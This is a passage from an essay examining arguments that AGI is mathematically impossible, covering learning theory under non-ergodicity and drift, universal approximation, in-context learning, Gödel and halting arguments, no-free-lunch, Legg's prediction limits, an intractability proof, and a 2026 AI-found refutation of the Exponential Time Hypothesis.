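R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is an input, such as an email, and y is the correct output, such as "spam". The true risk is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution that the model will face in use. Training lowers the empirical risk in the hope that the true risk will fall too. If the new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and there are enough training data for the model's flexibility, statisticians can prove that the two risks will probably be close.

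The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution changes, for instance because spammers invent new tricks. Landgrebe and Smith had already used this example in *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2019). They wrote that a learned model needs a stable environment, so spam filters often need retraining, and that a failing model does not alert its user. They contrasted spam, which people identify in a repetitive way, with the price of oil, which has no consistent relation to the political and economic events that drive it. In the 2026 reply they go further and say that for human intelligence the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training, because the process is non-ergodic.

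But a difference between the two distributions is distribution shift, which is separate from non-ergodicity. The bent coin is non-ergodic but involves no shift. Anyone who tosses their coin 1,000 times will very probably know its chance of heads to within about three percentage points, and that estimate will stay good for as long as they keep the coin.

Seasonal weather shows the reverse, because it can be ergodic and still cause distribution shift. In a town where every year's weather follows the same pattern, apart from random variation, one long record gives the same averages as all possible records, so the process is ergodic. Yet a model trained on July weather and used in January will fail because the distribution has shifted. Training on a few years of data would solve the problem, so even a real shift need not be a permanent obstacle.

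### What one history can teach

The bent coin is typical of a large class of processes called stationary, whose statistics do not depend on when someone starts to watch. Mathematicians have proved that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, as if one ergodic process were picked at random at the start and followed from then on. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) describes how to identify that process from the long-run frequencies along a single history.

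In *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013) argued that a learner should try to predict how the history that supplied its training data will continue, not an average over other histories that could have happened. A weather forecaster, for example, needs to predict this planet's weather, not the average over all the planets that might have formed. They proved that, with this aim, learning from a mixture takes no more data than learning from its components with the same guarantee, so ergodicity is not necessary for learning. They also pointed out that an ergodic process can converge arbitrarily slowly, so ergodicity does not ensure that a practical amount of data will be enough.

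The result has a limit that helps Landgrebe and Smith's case. One history may be no help in predicting the others, just as a person who has only tossed the 20 per cent coin cannot predict a neighbour's tosses. For this reason, a model that had learned from one person's conversations might fail with everyone else. However, developers train language models on the writing of a great many people, so the models have many histories to learn from.

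Ergodicity matters even less in online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction and can adjust. Hanneke (2022), in *Universally Consistent Online Learning with Arbitrarily Dependent Responses*, proved that ergodicity is "superfluous" here. The inputs may form any stationary process, and the correct answers may follow any pattern. The method keeps a growing list of candidate rules and gives more weight to those that have made fewer errors. In the long run, its average loss is no higher than that of any fixed rule, though it may still do badly if every fixed rule does badly.

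### When the process itself drifts

Landgrebe and Smith could accept all this and reply that human life is not stationary. Children grow up, languages change and people invent things. Learning theory also covers non-stationary processes, but with weaker guarantees.

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asked which processes let a learner acquire any rule from examples. For learning from a fixed set of examples, the condition is roughly that a sizeable share of the cases must not keep falling in regions the process has not visited before. All stationary processes meet this condition, and so do some that are not stationary. Counting upwards from 1 fails it. If each number had an arbitrary label, the first million labels would not help a learner predict the next. For online learning, Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, found a method that succeeds on every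 process where success is possible, provided there is a limit to how bad a single error can be. The method is a variant of a simple rule, which gives each new case the answer that was right for the most similar earlier case.

Hanneke's condition comes closer to Landgrebe and Smith's claim than non-ergodicity does. If human life kept producing wholly new situations much of the time, a machine could not learn every possible rule about it, however powerful its hardware. But it might still learn the rules that matter. In the counting example, a machine could easily learn to label numbers as odd or even. Hanneke also proved that no statistical test can reliably tell from data whether a process meets the condition. So neither engineers nor Landgrebe and Smith can use a record of human behaviour to prove whether it is learnable in this sense.

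Theorists can calculate how much accuracy a learner loses when a system changes gradually. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) explains the trade-off in choosing how many past examples to use. Let Δ be the most that the probability of any event can change from one example to the next, and let ν measure the flexibility of the rules the learner considers. A learner that uses the latest r examples has an error of about √(ν/r) because the sample is small, and another of about rΔ because the older examples are out of date. The best r makes the two about equal and leaves an error of the order of (νΔ)^(1/3).

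For example, if ν = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best r is 1,000, ignoring constant factors, because √(10/1,000) and 1,000 × 0.0001 are both 0.1. With 100,000 examples, the error from sampling would fall to 0.01, but the bound on the error from drift would rise to 10, which is too large to guarantee anything.

In the worst case, no method can achieve a lower order of error than this. The limit is mathematical in the sense that the error can be reduced, but only very slowly. Storing a longer record of the past or using a faster processor does not help. Collecting examples faster does, because the world then changes less between one example and the next. But if the world drifts at a steady pace, cutting the error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many examples a day.

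The learner does not have to know the speed of the drift in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the number it uses until the longer record differs from the shorter one by more than chance would explain. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) contains a similar result for a correct rule that changes at varying speeds, where the error bounds grow as the change speeds up. These methods track change by learning from fresh examples, so they offer little protection just after a sudden break.

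### Shift without new answers

A harder problem arises if the learner can observe the new situation but nobody supplies correct answers there. A hospital might buy a diagnostic program that learned from another hospital's patients, before any doctor has checked its results on the new ones. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, sets out the standard guarantee for such cases:

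error in the new situation ≤ training error + joint error + discrepancy

The joint error is the smallest total error, across the two situations, of any single rule the learner could choose. The discrepancy measures how much more the learner's rule can disagree with another of these rules on the new inputs than on the old ones. If the training error is 3 per cent, the joint error 2 per cent and the discrepancy 5 per cent, the program will be wrong in at most 10 per cent of cases at the new hospital.

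The learner can estimate the discrepancy from the new patients' records alone, but in general it cannot estimate the joint error without the correct diagnoses. If the same symptoms indicate one disease at the first hospital and a different one at the second, no single rule works at both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that training only on the first situation is then hopeless. So Landgrebe and Smith are right that a good record in training does not by itself guarantee anything about a changed world. But the guarantee weakens gradually as the change grows, and their argument works only if it is worthless in every case that matters for intelligence.

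Their claim that a model cannot signal its own failure is less accurate. Researchers have designed learners that either produce a rule with an error guarantee or produce none because they detect a shift in the data. Stavropoulos tightened the guarantee by removing the training error from the bound, and showed that this stronger learning can require a lot of computation. One example is learning rules that divide cases with a flat boundary in a space of d dimensions. If the learner may exceed the guaranteed error by ε, the computation required by a broad family of algorithms, including the usual training methods, grows at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. Under that formula, halving ε squares the computation. Here the mathematics of the problem determines how much computation a learner needs, and faster machines improve accuracy only a little.

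If some correct answers from the new situation are available, people can measure changes in the relation between inputs and answers as well as changes in the inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) provides estimators for both.

No theorem determines how fast the human world drifts or how much of it recurs, but human beings provide some evidence. In the 2026 reply, Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". In 2019, however, they explained human competence by mechanisms that evolution has hardwired into the brain, and cited experiments in which infants knew a good deal about solid objects before they could speak. Natural selection acted only on past environments, yet it produced brains that cope with cities and aeroplanes. The past of a changing world must therefore contain a lot that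 is useful for its future. Landgrebe and Smith can still deny that an algorithm could extract it, but they would need a reason other than non-ergodicity.

### Can a neural network represent the right function?

Some defenders of neural networks answer Landgrebe and Smith with the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik and two colleagues, proved early versions of it in 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any permitted error, however small. The theorem guarantees that a network of the form

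g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b)

stays within that error of f everywhere on the set, if it has enough units. A, b and C are tables of adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed continuous function that must not be a polynomial.

For example, if σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, each unit can put one bend in a line. Ten units can then follow the curve x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025. Beyond 1 the network continues in a straight line, so at x = 2 it outputs 2.9 instead of the correct 4.

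Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but name three restrictions on its use:

- It shows that suitable parameters exist, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them.
- It covers fixed functions on bounded domains, whereas complex systems have open and shifting ones.
- It presupposes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they think non-ergodicity calls into question.

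They are right that the theorem does not prove that AGI is possible. Whether training finds good parameters must be tested by experiment, and the failure at x = 2 shows how badly a network can perform outside the range of its examples.

Their point about open domains is weaker, because a machine's sensors have a limited range. A camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can produce only a fixed, though gigantic, set of images. A new kind of vehicle appears as a new image within that set. The training data may contain nothing like it, though, which is distribution shift again.

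A non-ergodic process can still have a stable function for a network to learn if that function takes the whole history as its input. Suppose someone draws a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The best forecast for the next toss is then (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). After 8 heads in 10 tosses, that gives 9/12, or 75 per cent. The formula never changes, but its forecasts adapt to the coin as the tosses accumulate.

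### Networks that adapt as they read

Large language models appear to work in this way. Their predictions improve as they read more of a prompt, even though their parameters stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) studied it with deliberately non-ergodic data. They trained transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict each toss of a coin from the earlier tosses. Each sequence of tosses came from one coin, drawn at random from a bag of N coins with different biases. With three coins, for instance, the chances of heads were 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The network was not told which coin was in use.

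The networks came close to the best possible predictions. On a fair coin, their forecasts at first got worse, as an ideal forecaster's would. With three coins in the bag, a single head raises the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss from 50 to 58 per cent, because a coin that favours heads is now more likely. More tosses then correct the mistake. With many coins in the bag, the avoidable part of the uncertainty, averaged over all the coins, was about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ tosses, in the natural units of information theory, so doubling the number of tosses halved it.

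In another test the team mixed two kinds of artificial text, one about a Mr Dursley and one about a Mr Wonka. The trained networks could not predict which name would follow the first "Mr", but once a name had appeared, they gave it a high probability after the next "Mr". This ability emerged fairly suddenly during training, together with a mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it.

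These experiments bear directly on the formal argument, because the network learned to adapt when its data were non-ergodic. When Riechers and colleagues trained a network on one biased coin, which is an ergodic process, it did not improve as it read, because the earlier tosses contained nothing it had not already learned. With a bag of coins, which is a non-ergodic process, there was something to find out in each new sequence, and the network learned to find it.

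But the experiments are small, and every coin in the tests came from the same bag as the coins in training. The researchers say their results concern adaptation within the range of the training data, and they leave adaptation beyond it to future work. Landgrebe and Smith's claim is mainly about situations outside that range. The results therefore refute the inference that a system is unlearnable because it is non-ergodic, but they don't show that a machine can cope with something truly new.

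### Uses that nobody could list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a related argument about novelty in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They start from affordances, the uses that things offer to a living being. A coin, for example, can buy things, turn a screw or stop a table from wobbling. They argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance. They infer that algorithms cannot deal with affordances, that only organisms can exploit new ones, and that AGI is therefore out of reach "in the current algorithmic frame of AI research".

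The argument resembles Landgrebe and Smith's point that complex systems acquire new variables, but does not depend on averages or distributions. Kauffman and Roli argued earlier, in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), that even set theory cannot capture affordances, and that nobody can therefore deduce the course of evolution from a mathematical theory based on sets.

*Emergence of Organisms* gives the example of robots sweeping a floor that happens to have bumps near the sockets where they recharge. One robot runs into an obstacle and gets a dent that exactly fits the bumps. The dent helps it reach the sockets faster, though no designer would have listed a dent among the robot's useful features.

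An algorithm could still exploit the dent. A program could try different routes, measure how long each took to reach a socket, and repeat the quickest. It would soon favour the bumps. It would need a clock and a battery gauge, but not a variable for dents.

An algorithm does not need a list of the cases it can handle. A short program can add any two whole numbers, though nobody could list every pair. The possible uses of an object may be open-ended, but a robot's motors can only put it in a limited number of postures. If an arm has seven joints and each can take a thousand positions, it has 10²¹ possible postures. Turning a screw with a coin is a new sequence of these same postures. There are far too many sequences to try one by one, so the machine needs a good way to guess which are worth trying. Finding new uses is therefore a search problem, and both compute and better models can help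 with it.

*Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* takes nearly the opposite view to Roli and colleagues. It notes that people can imagine using an object in ways they never have, and holds that such insights "must be computable" from the structure of their memories. It proposes a robot design that could learn affordances from experience, but does not demonstrate it, and the claim about memory is as much an assumption as the claim it opposes. Bugbee, in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, concluded that Kauffman's earlier arguments fail to show that evolution involves spaces of possibilities which nobody can completely describe in advance.

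Roli and colleagues also hold that a machine's actions, unlike an organism's, do not arise from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in the forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that this history is just memory, which language models have in their trained parameters and in the prompt. The reply is fair about memory, but it does not address the idea that organisms set their own goals.

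That idea has since become central to the argument. *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that organisms pick out what matters to them based on goals they set for themselves, and that no algorithm can completely capture this process. In a July 2026 podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, Jaeger still treats the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

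Even if no algorithm captures this ability completely, AGI might not need one that does. People can give a machine its goals, but it would still have to work out which facts matter for reaching them. Humans often get this wrong, and a machine that did so no more often than they do would meet the standard.

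## Which mathematical limits on machines have been proved?

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, but their arguments from the brain's complexity and from non-ergodicity don't prove it. Mathematicians have proved other limits on machines. Several apply to every computer, however large, while others depend on conjectures. AI systems refuted one of the best known of these conjectures in October 2026.

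### The halting problem

No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Any proposed solution would be wrong about a program that ran it on its own code and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The essential idea of this proof is in Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

The proof assumes that programs have unlimited memory. On a computer with a fixed memory of b bits, it is possible in principle to work out whether a program will ever stop, because the memory has only 2ᵇ possible states. A program that runs for more than 2ᵇ steps must have repeated a state, so it will loop for ever. With just 1,000 bits, however, that test could take about 10³⁰¹ steps, far too many to run in practice.

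The theorem rules out a program that is right about all programs, but it allows one that is right about many and answers "don't know" about the rest. Computer scientists have built such programs and used them to check real software, including the drivers that connect a computer to its printer or screen.

As far as anyone knows, people can't work out for every program whether it will stop, either. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that this search never stops, which is Fermat's last theorem. The halting problem would count against AGI only if people could do something in mathematics that no program can.

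### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do something no machine can, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, the first published in 1989. Both relied on a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that allow a machine to check every proof. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

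For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G about whole numbers that is true if and only if F cannot prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That is equivalent to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true.

Lucas and Penrose argued that no program can produce exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can establish. If one could, they reasoned, those truths would be the theorems of some formal system F. The mathematician could follow Gödel's reasoning and see that F's Gödel sentence G is true, but F could not prove G, so the program would not match the mathematician. Penrose inferred that human thought must involve a process that no Turing machine can carry out. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026)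 points out that thought could still be some other kind of computation.

The standard reply goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F here is a complete description of the mathematician's own abilities, which might be as complicated as a description of the brain, and nobody may be able to know that it is consistent. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on a handful of axioms and believed they were sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

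Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they accept after careful reflection. This reply accounts for slips, but it does not show that everything they would accept on reflection is consistent.

Being unable to prove a particular truth also does not make a mind inferior. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but this is not a defect in Lucas's intelligence. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, they would have shown only that machines cannot recognise the truth of some very unusual sentences. Such a machine could still handle the problems people meet as well as people do.

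### Why no learner is best at everything

David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for optimisation in 1997. In the learning case, if every possible rule connecting inputs with outputs is equally likely, all learners are equally accurate, on average, on inputs they have not seen.

For example, suppose three yes-or-no features describe a mushroom, so there are eight kinds. A rule labels each kind as edible or poisonous, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the correct labels for seven kinds and has to guess the eighth. Two of the 256 rules fit those seven labels, and they disagree about the eighth kind, so any guess is right half the time, however much computing power the learner has.

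The theorem depends on the assumption that all rules are equally likely, but almost all possible rules are nothing like those of our world. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, and about 2 to the power 10³⁰ ways to sort them into two classes. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ programs of up to a million bits, so such programs can carry out only a tiny fraction of these sortings. The only way to specify a typical sorting is to list the class of every picture. In a world where such rules were typical, past experience would be useless, and animals would gain nothing from being able to learn.

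Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that a good model exists for any given computable function, even though no single model is good for all of them. A learner's success depends on its inductive bias, which is its built-in preference for some rules over others. Convolutional networks, for instance, apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, which suits photographs because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere.

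Guerzhoy adds that whether learning from experience works depends on what our universe is like, so anyone who argues that it must fail has to provide evidence about this universe. Landgrebe and Smith therefore cannot derive their conclusion from the no free lunch theorems. They would have to show that human life has as few recurrent patterns as they suppose.

### Powerful predictors have to be large

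Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a limit on prediction that does not average over all possible worlds. He started from an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, which uses every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. It quickly learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate, but it is not computable, meaning that no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a computable method could be similarly simple and general.

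Legg considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program generates. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no mistakes. He allowed his predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

Even so, every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. One can construct this sequence by running the predictor, writing down the opposite of its guess, and repeating. If a predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last digit will recur, this method produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, an extremely simple sequence that the predictor gets wrong every time. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same trick. A predictor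 that makes random choices does no better than chance on a sequence built by always writing down the digit it is less likely to guess.

Legg used this to derive a minimum size for a predictor. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It cannot learn the sequence constructed to defeat it, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. But the program for that sequence consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so the predictor must be at least about n bits long.

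Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts the next digit using one whose output matches the digits so far. It must also include the number of these programs that produce digits forever, so that it does not wait for the others. No general method can compute that number, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. So the predictor exists, but for large n it may be impossible to write down.

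So program size, and therefore storage, limits what a machine can learn. A program that can learn every sequence of complexity up to 8 billion needs about 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte. Doubling the storage allows for sequences twice as complex, so this limit rises in proportion to storage. A neural network with a trillion 16-bit parameters needs two terabytes, although its complexity in Legg's sense may be lower, because a shorter program might produce the same network from its training data.

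A sequence can be complex and still easy to learn, so the result does not imply that a competent machine has to be complex. If a million random digits repeat for ever, the complexity of the sequence is about a million, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it. Legg proved more generally that one small predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit some program produces in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. Only sequences that take longer than this to compute can require a large predictor.

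The small predictor uses computation in place of storage, but the amount it needs quickly becomes impractical. After reading n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and adopts the first one, in a fixed order, that fits those digits. After 20 digits, it runs about two million programs for two million steps each, about 4 trillion steps in total. After 100 digits, the total is about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps.

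If predictors have to answer in a reasonable time, the minimum size matters again. Legg pointed out that his argument also works for measures of complexity that include computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. A predictor that answers within a second will fail on a sequence that another computer can produce at nearly the same speed, but that computer has to run a copy of the predictor. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors might run such a copy, whereas the weather does not depend on anyone's forecast.

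Legg's last theorem shows that every consistent formal system rich enough to describe predictors has a limit m. For any n greater than m, some predictors can learn all sequences of complexity up to n, but the system cannot prove this of any particular predictor.

The argument uses a program that goes through all possible proofs in the system until it finds one for some predictor, and then prints that predictor. This program can be short because it contains the rules of the system, which have a fixed length, and the number n, which takes only 20 bits to write when n is a million. If the search succeeded, the program would be a complete description of the predictor. But the predictor has no description much shorter than n bits, so for large n the search never succeeds. Legg estimated that m would be of the order of 1,000 bits (about 125 bytes) for reasonable choices of system.

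He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Of all the proved limits, this one comes closest to Landgrebe and Smith's idea that a good model may exist but be out of reach of mathematics. But the theorem only rules out proving that a predictor is that powerful, not finding one. Engineers who train a network usually test it on examples instead of proving what it can learn.

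### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In a 2026 paper, Guerzhoy sorted sceptical arguments about language models by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, requires too much computation, or cannot be learned from a feasible amount of data. He also allowed for claims that the networks cannot represent the right function or that language is not computation. A surprising number of the arguments concern learning. Landgrebe and Smith's latest position also concerns learning, since they no longer say that the brain's dynamics are uncomputable, only that people cannot obtain the right model.

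Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made the boldest argument of this type in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they announced a proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. If the time grows like 2ⁿ, faster machines soon stop helping much. Van Rooij and her colleagues concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

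Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance:

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, and |B| and |Bₛ| are their sizes. The margin ε(n) may be small, but must not shrink faster than some power of 1/n, where n measures the size of the situations. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 possible actions are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do a little better. The method used to find the program also only has to succeed with non-negligible probability.

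According to the theorem, even this modest task is intractable. The proof links it to a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. In that problem, one is given example inputs with yes-or-no answers. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and one must determine which is true. A fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve this one, because one could apply the method to the examples and test whether the resulting program does better than guessing.

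The proof by van Rooij and her colleagues depends on an unproved assumption. NP is the class of problems for which a machine can check a proposed answer in tractable time, and P is the class of problems it can also solve in tractable time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. The proof assumes something slightly stronger, that even algorithms that make random choices cannot solve all NP problems in tractable time.

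In the 2024 paper, Guerzhoy objects to the use of D for two different things, not to this assumption. In the informal account, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns from every such distribution, which computer scientists already believed. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

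The proof would work just as well if "human behaviour" were replaced by "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks have classified ImageNet photographs successfully since 2012. Guerzhoy notes that the proof would also imply that learning to tell whether a picture is darker or brighter than average grey is intractable, although that task is trivial.

Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Known examples of unlearnable data come from sources such as cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is unlearnable in this way.

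Guerzhoy considers whether one could repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so some of their behaviour must be unlearnable. But people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. If the data include what they write down, the steps become easier to learn. If someone encodes messages with a secret random key that the data omit, no learner can predict the result, but neither could a human observer. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and he leaves open whether someone could repair the proof. His paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

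In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem and predicted that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. They did not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They allowed that AI systems may predict or mimic people in "well-circumscribed tasks", and they could argue that ImageNet is one of these. But the proof does not distinguish narrow tasks from general ones, so it gives no reason to think that only general ones are intractable. Guerzhoy's objection therefore stands, and the theorem does not establish a limit on AGI.

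Human beings are some evidence about tractability. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes the Tractable Cognition thesis, a common assumption in cognitive science that people can do only what their limited resources allow in a realistic time. If the thesis is right and cognition is computation, a program for human-like behaviour need not require an impractical amount of computation, and the difficulty lies in finding it.

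In 2026 Guerzhoy went further and argued that a physical process has already found such a program. If that task were intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because intractability concerns how the computation required grows as a problem gets larger, whereas evolution produced one kind of human brain, over about four billion years and without having to match any record of behaviour.

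### A conjectured limit that fell

Until October 2026, many computer scientists assumed a more precise limit than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Each condition involves three yes-or-no variables, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means one can translate every problem in NP into it, so a tractable algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P = NP.

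In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. A strong version is roughly the conjecture that, as the conditions get longer, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

The evidence for exponential difficulty was mainly that people had tried and failed to find much faster algorithms. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called it a reasonable conjecture because the best algorithms barely improved on brute force after more than fifty years of effort. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow warned that nobody could be completely confident of the strong version of the conjecture, but he thought a refutation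 was unlikely in the near future.

A refutation came ten years later, from AI systems. OpenAI announced one on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (pieces of words) in the process. Both companies provided versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof in November. The main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively.

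In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the time that OpenAI's algorithm needs. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is 2 to the power

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n approaches zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every c > 0. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for n = 65,536, about 0.66 for n = 2¹⁰⁰ and about 0.13 for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

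The refutation removed a supposed mathematical limit, but its algorithm makes no real problem easier to solve. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries all combinations unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

It did remove the support for many other supposed limits. Researchers had shown, for example, that if the strong version holds, no algorithm can compute the edit distance between two texts (the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other) in much less than quadratic time. Such limits may still hold, as Fortnow stresses, but they now need a new argument. He also points out that the new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, because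 translating it into 3-SAT produces too many variables.

One conjectured limit that has held up is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to certain problems are hard to find if P ≠ NP. In 2016 Fortnow named it as another assumption that might be false, but in early October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of it, along with solutions to several hundred other open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) noted that none of these results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, which remains open.

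P ≠ NP has not been proved, but the case for it is stronger than the case for ETH was. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for believing it. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem without finding one. The second, which the post presents as more compelling, is that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. Landgrebe and Smith have no reason comparable to the second for their claim that nobody can model the mind. Their evidence is largely that people have tried and failed, and the fall of ETH shows how suddenly a record of failure can end.

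The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), so refuting ETH would not affect it, but a proof that P = NP would invalidate it. The undecidability of the halting problem, Gödel's theorem, the no free lunch theorems and Legg's results assume neither ETH nor P ≠ NP, so they would hold in either case.

Fortnow's *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* (2009) explains that if P = NP, and the algorithm were fast in practice, a computer could learn by finding the smallest program consistent with the data. This would make vision and translation trivial and improve weather forecasts. The computer could also work out Turing's small program on the Manchester computer from its recorded replies, because it is easy to check whether a proposed program gives the same replies within a set time. Better measurements would still be necessary wherever the data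 did not contain enough information.

If P ≠ NP, as most experts expect, some problems will stay intractable for every machine, but we can conclude little from this about how capable machines can be. The theory usually concerns the worst cases. For the travelling salesman problem, the best method with a guaranteed running time takes about 2ⁿ steps for n points, yet in 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that a small advantage in intelligence can bring large returns, so a machine can outperform people without solving much larger problems than they do. A delivery company's software can do better than a human planner without finding the perfect route.

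## How fast does computing power grow, and what would stop it?

Hardware limits change every year, unlike limits proved by a theorem, and several forecasters have used this change to predict when machines will match people. They estimate how much computing a human brain does, work out when that much will be affordable, and assume that competence will follow soon afterwards. Landgrebe and Smith reject this last assumption.

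### Counting the brain's operations

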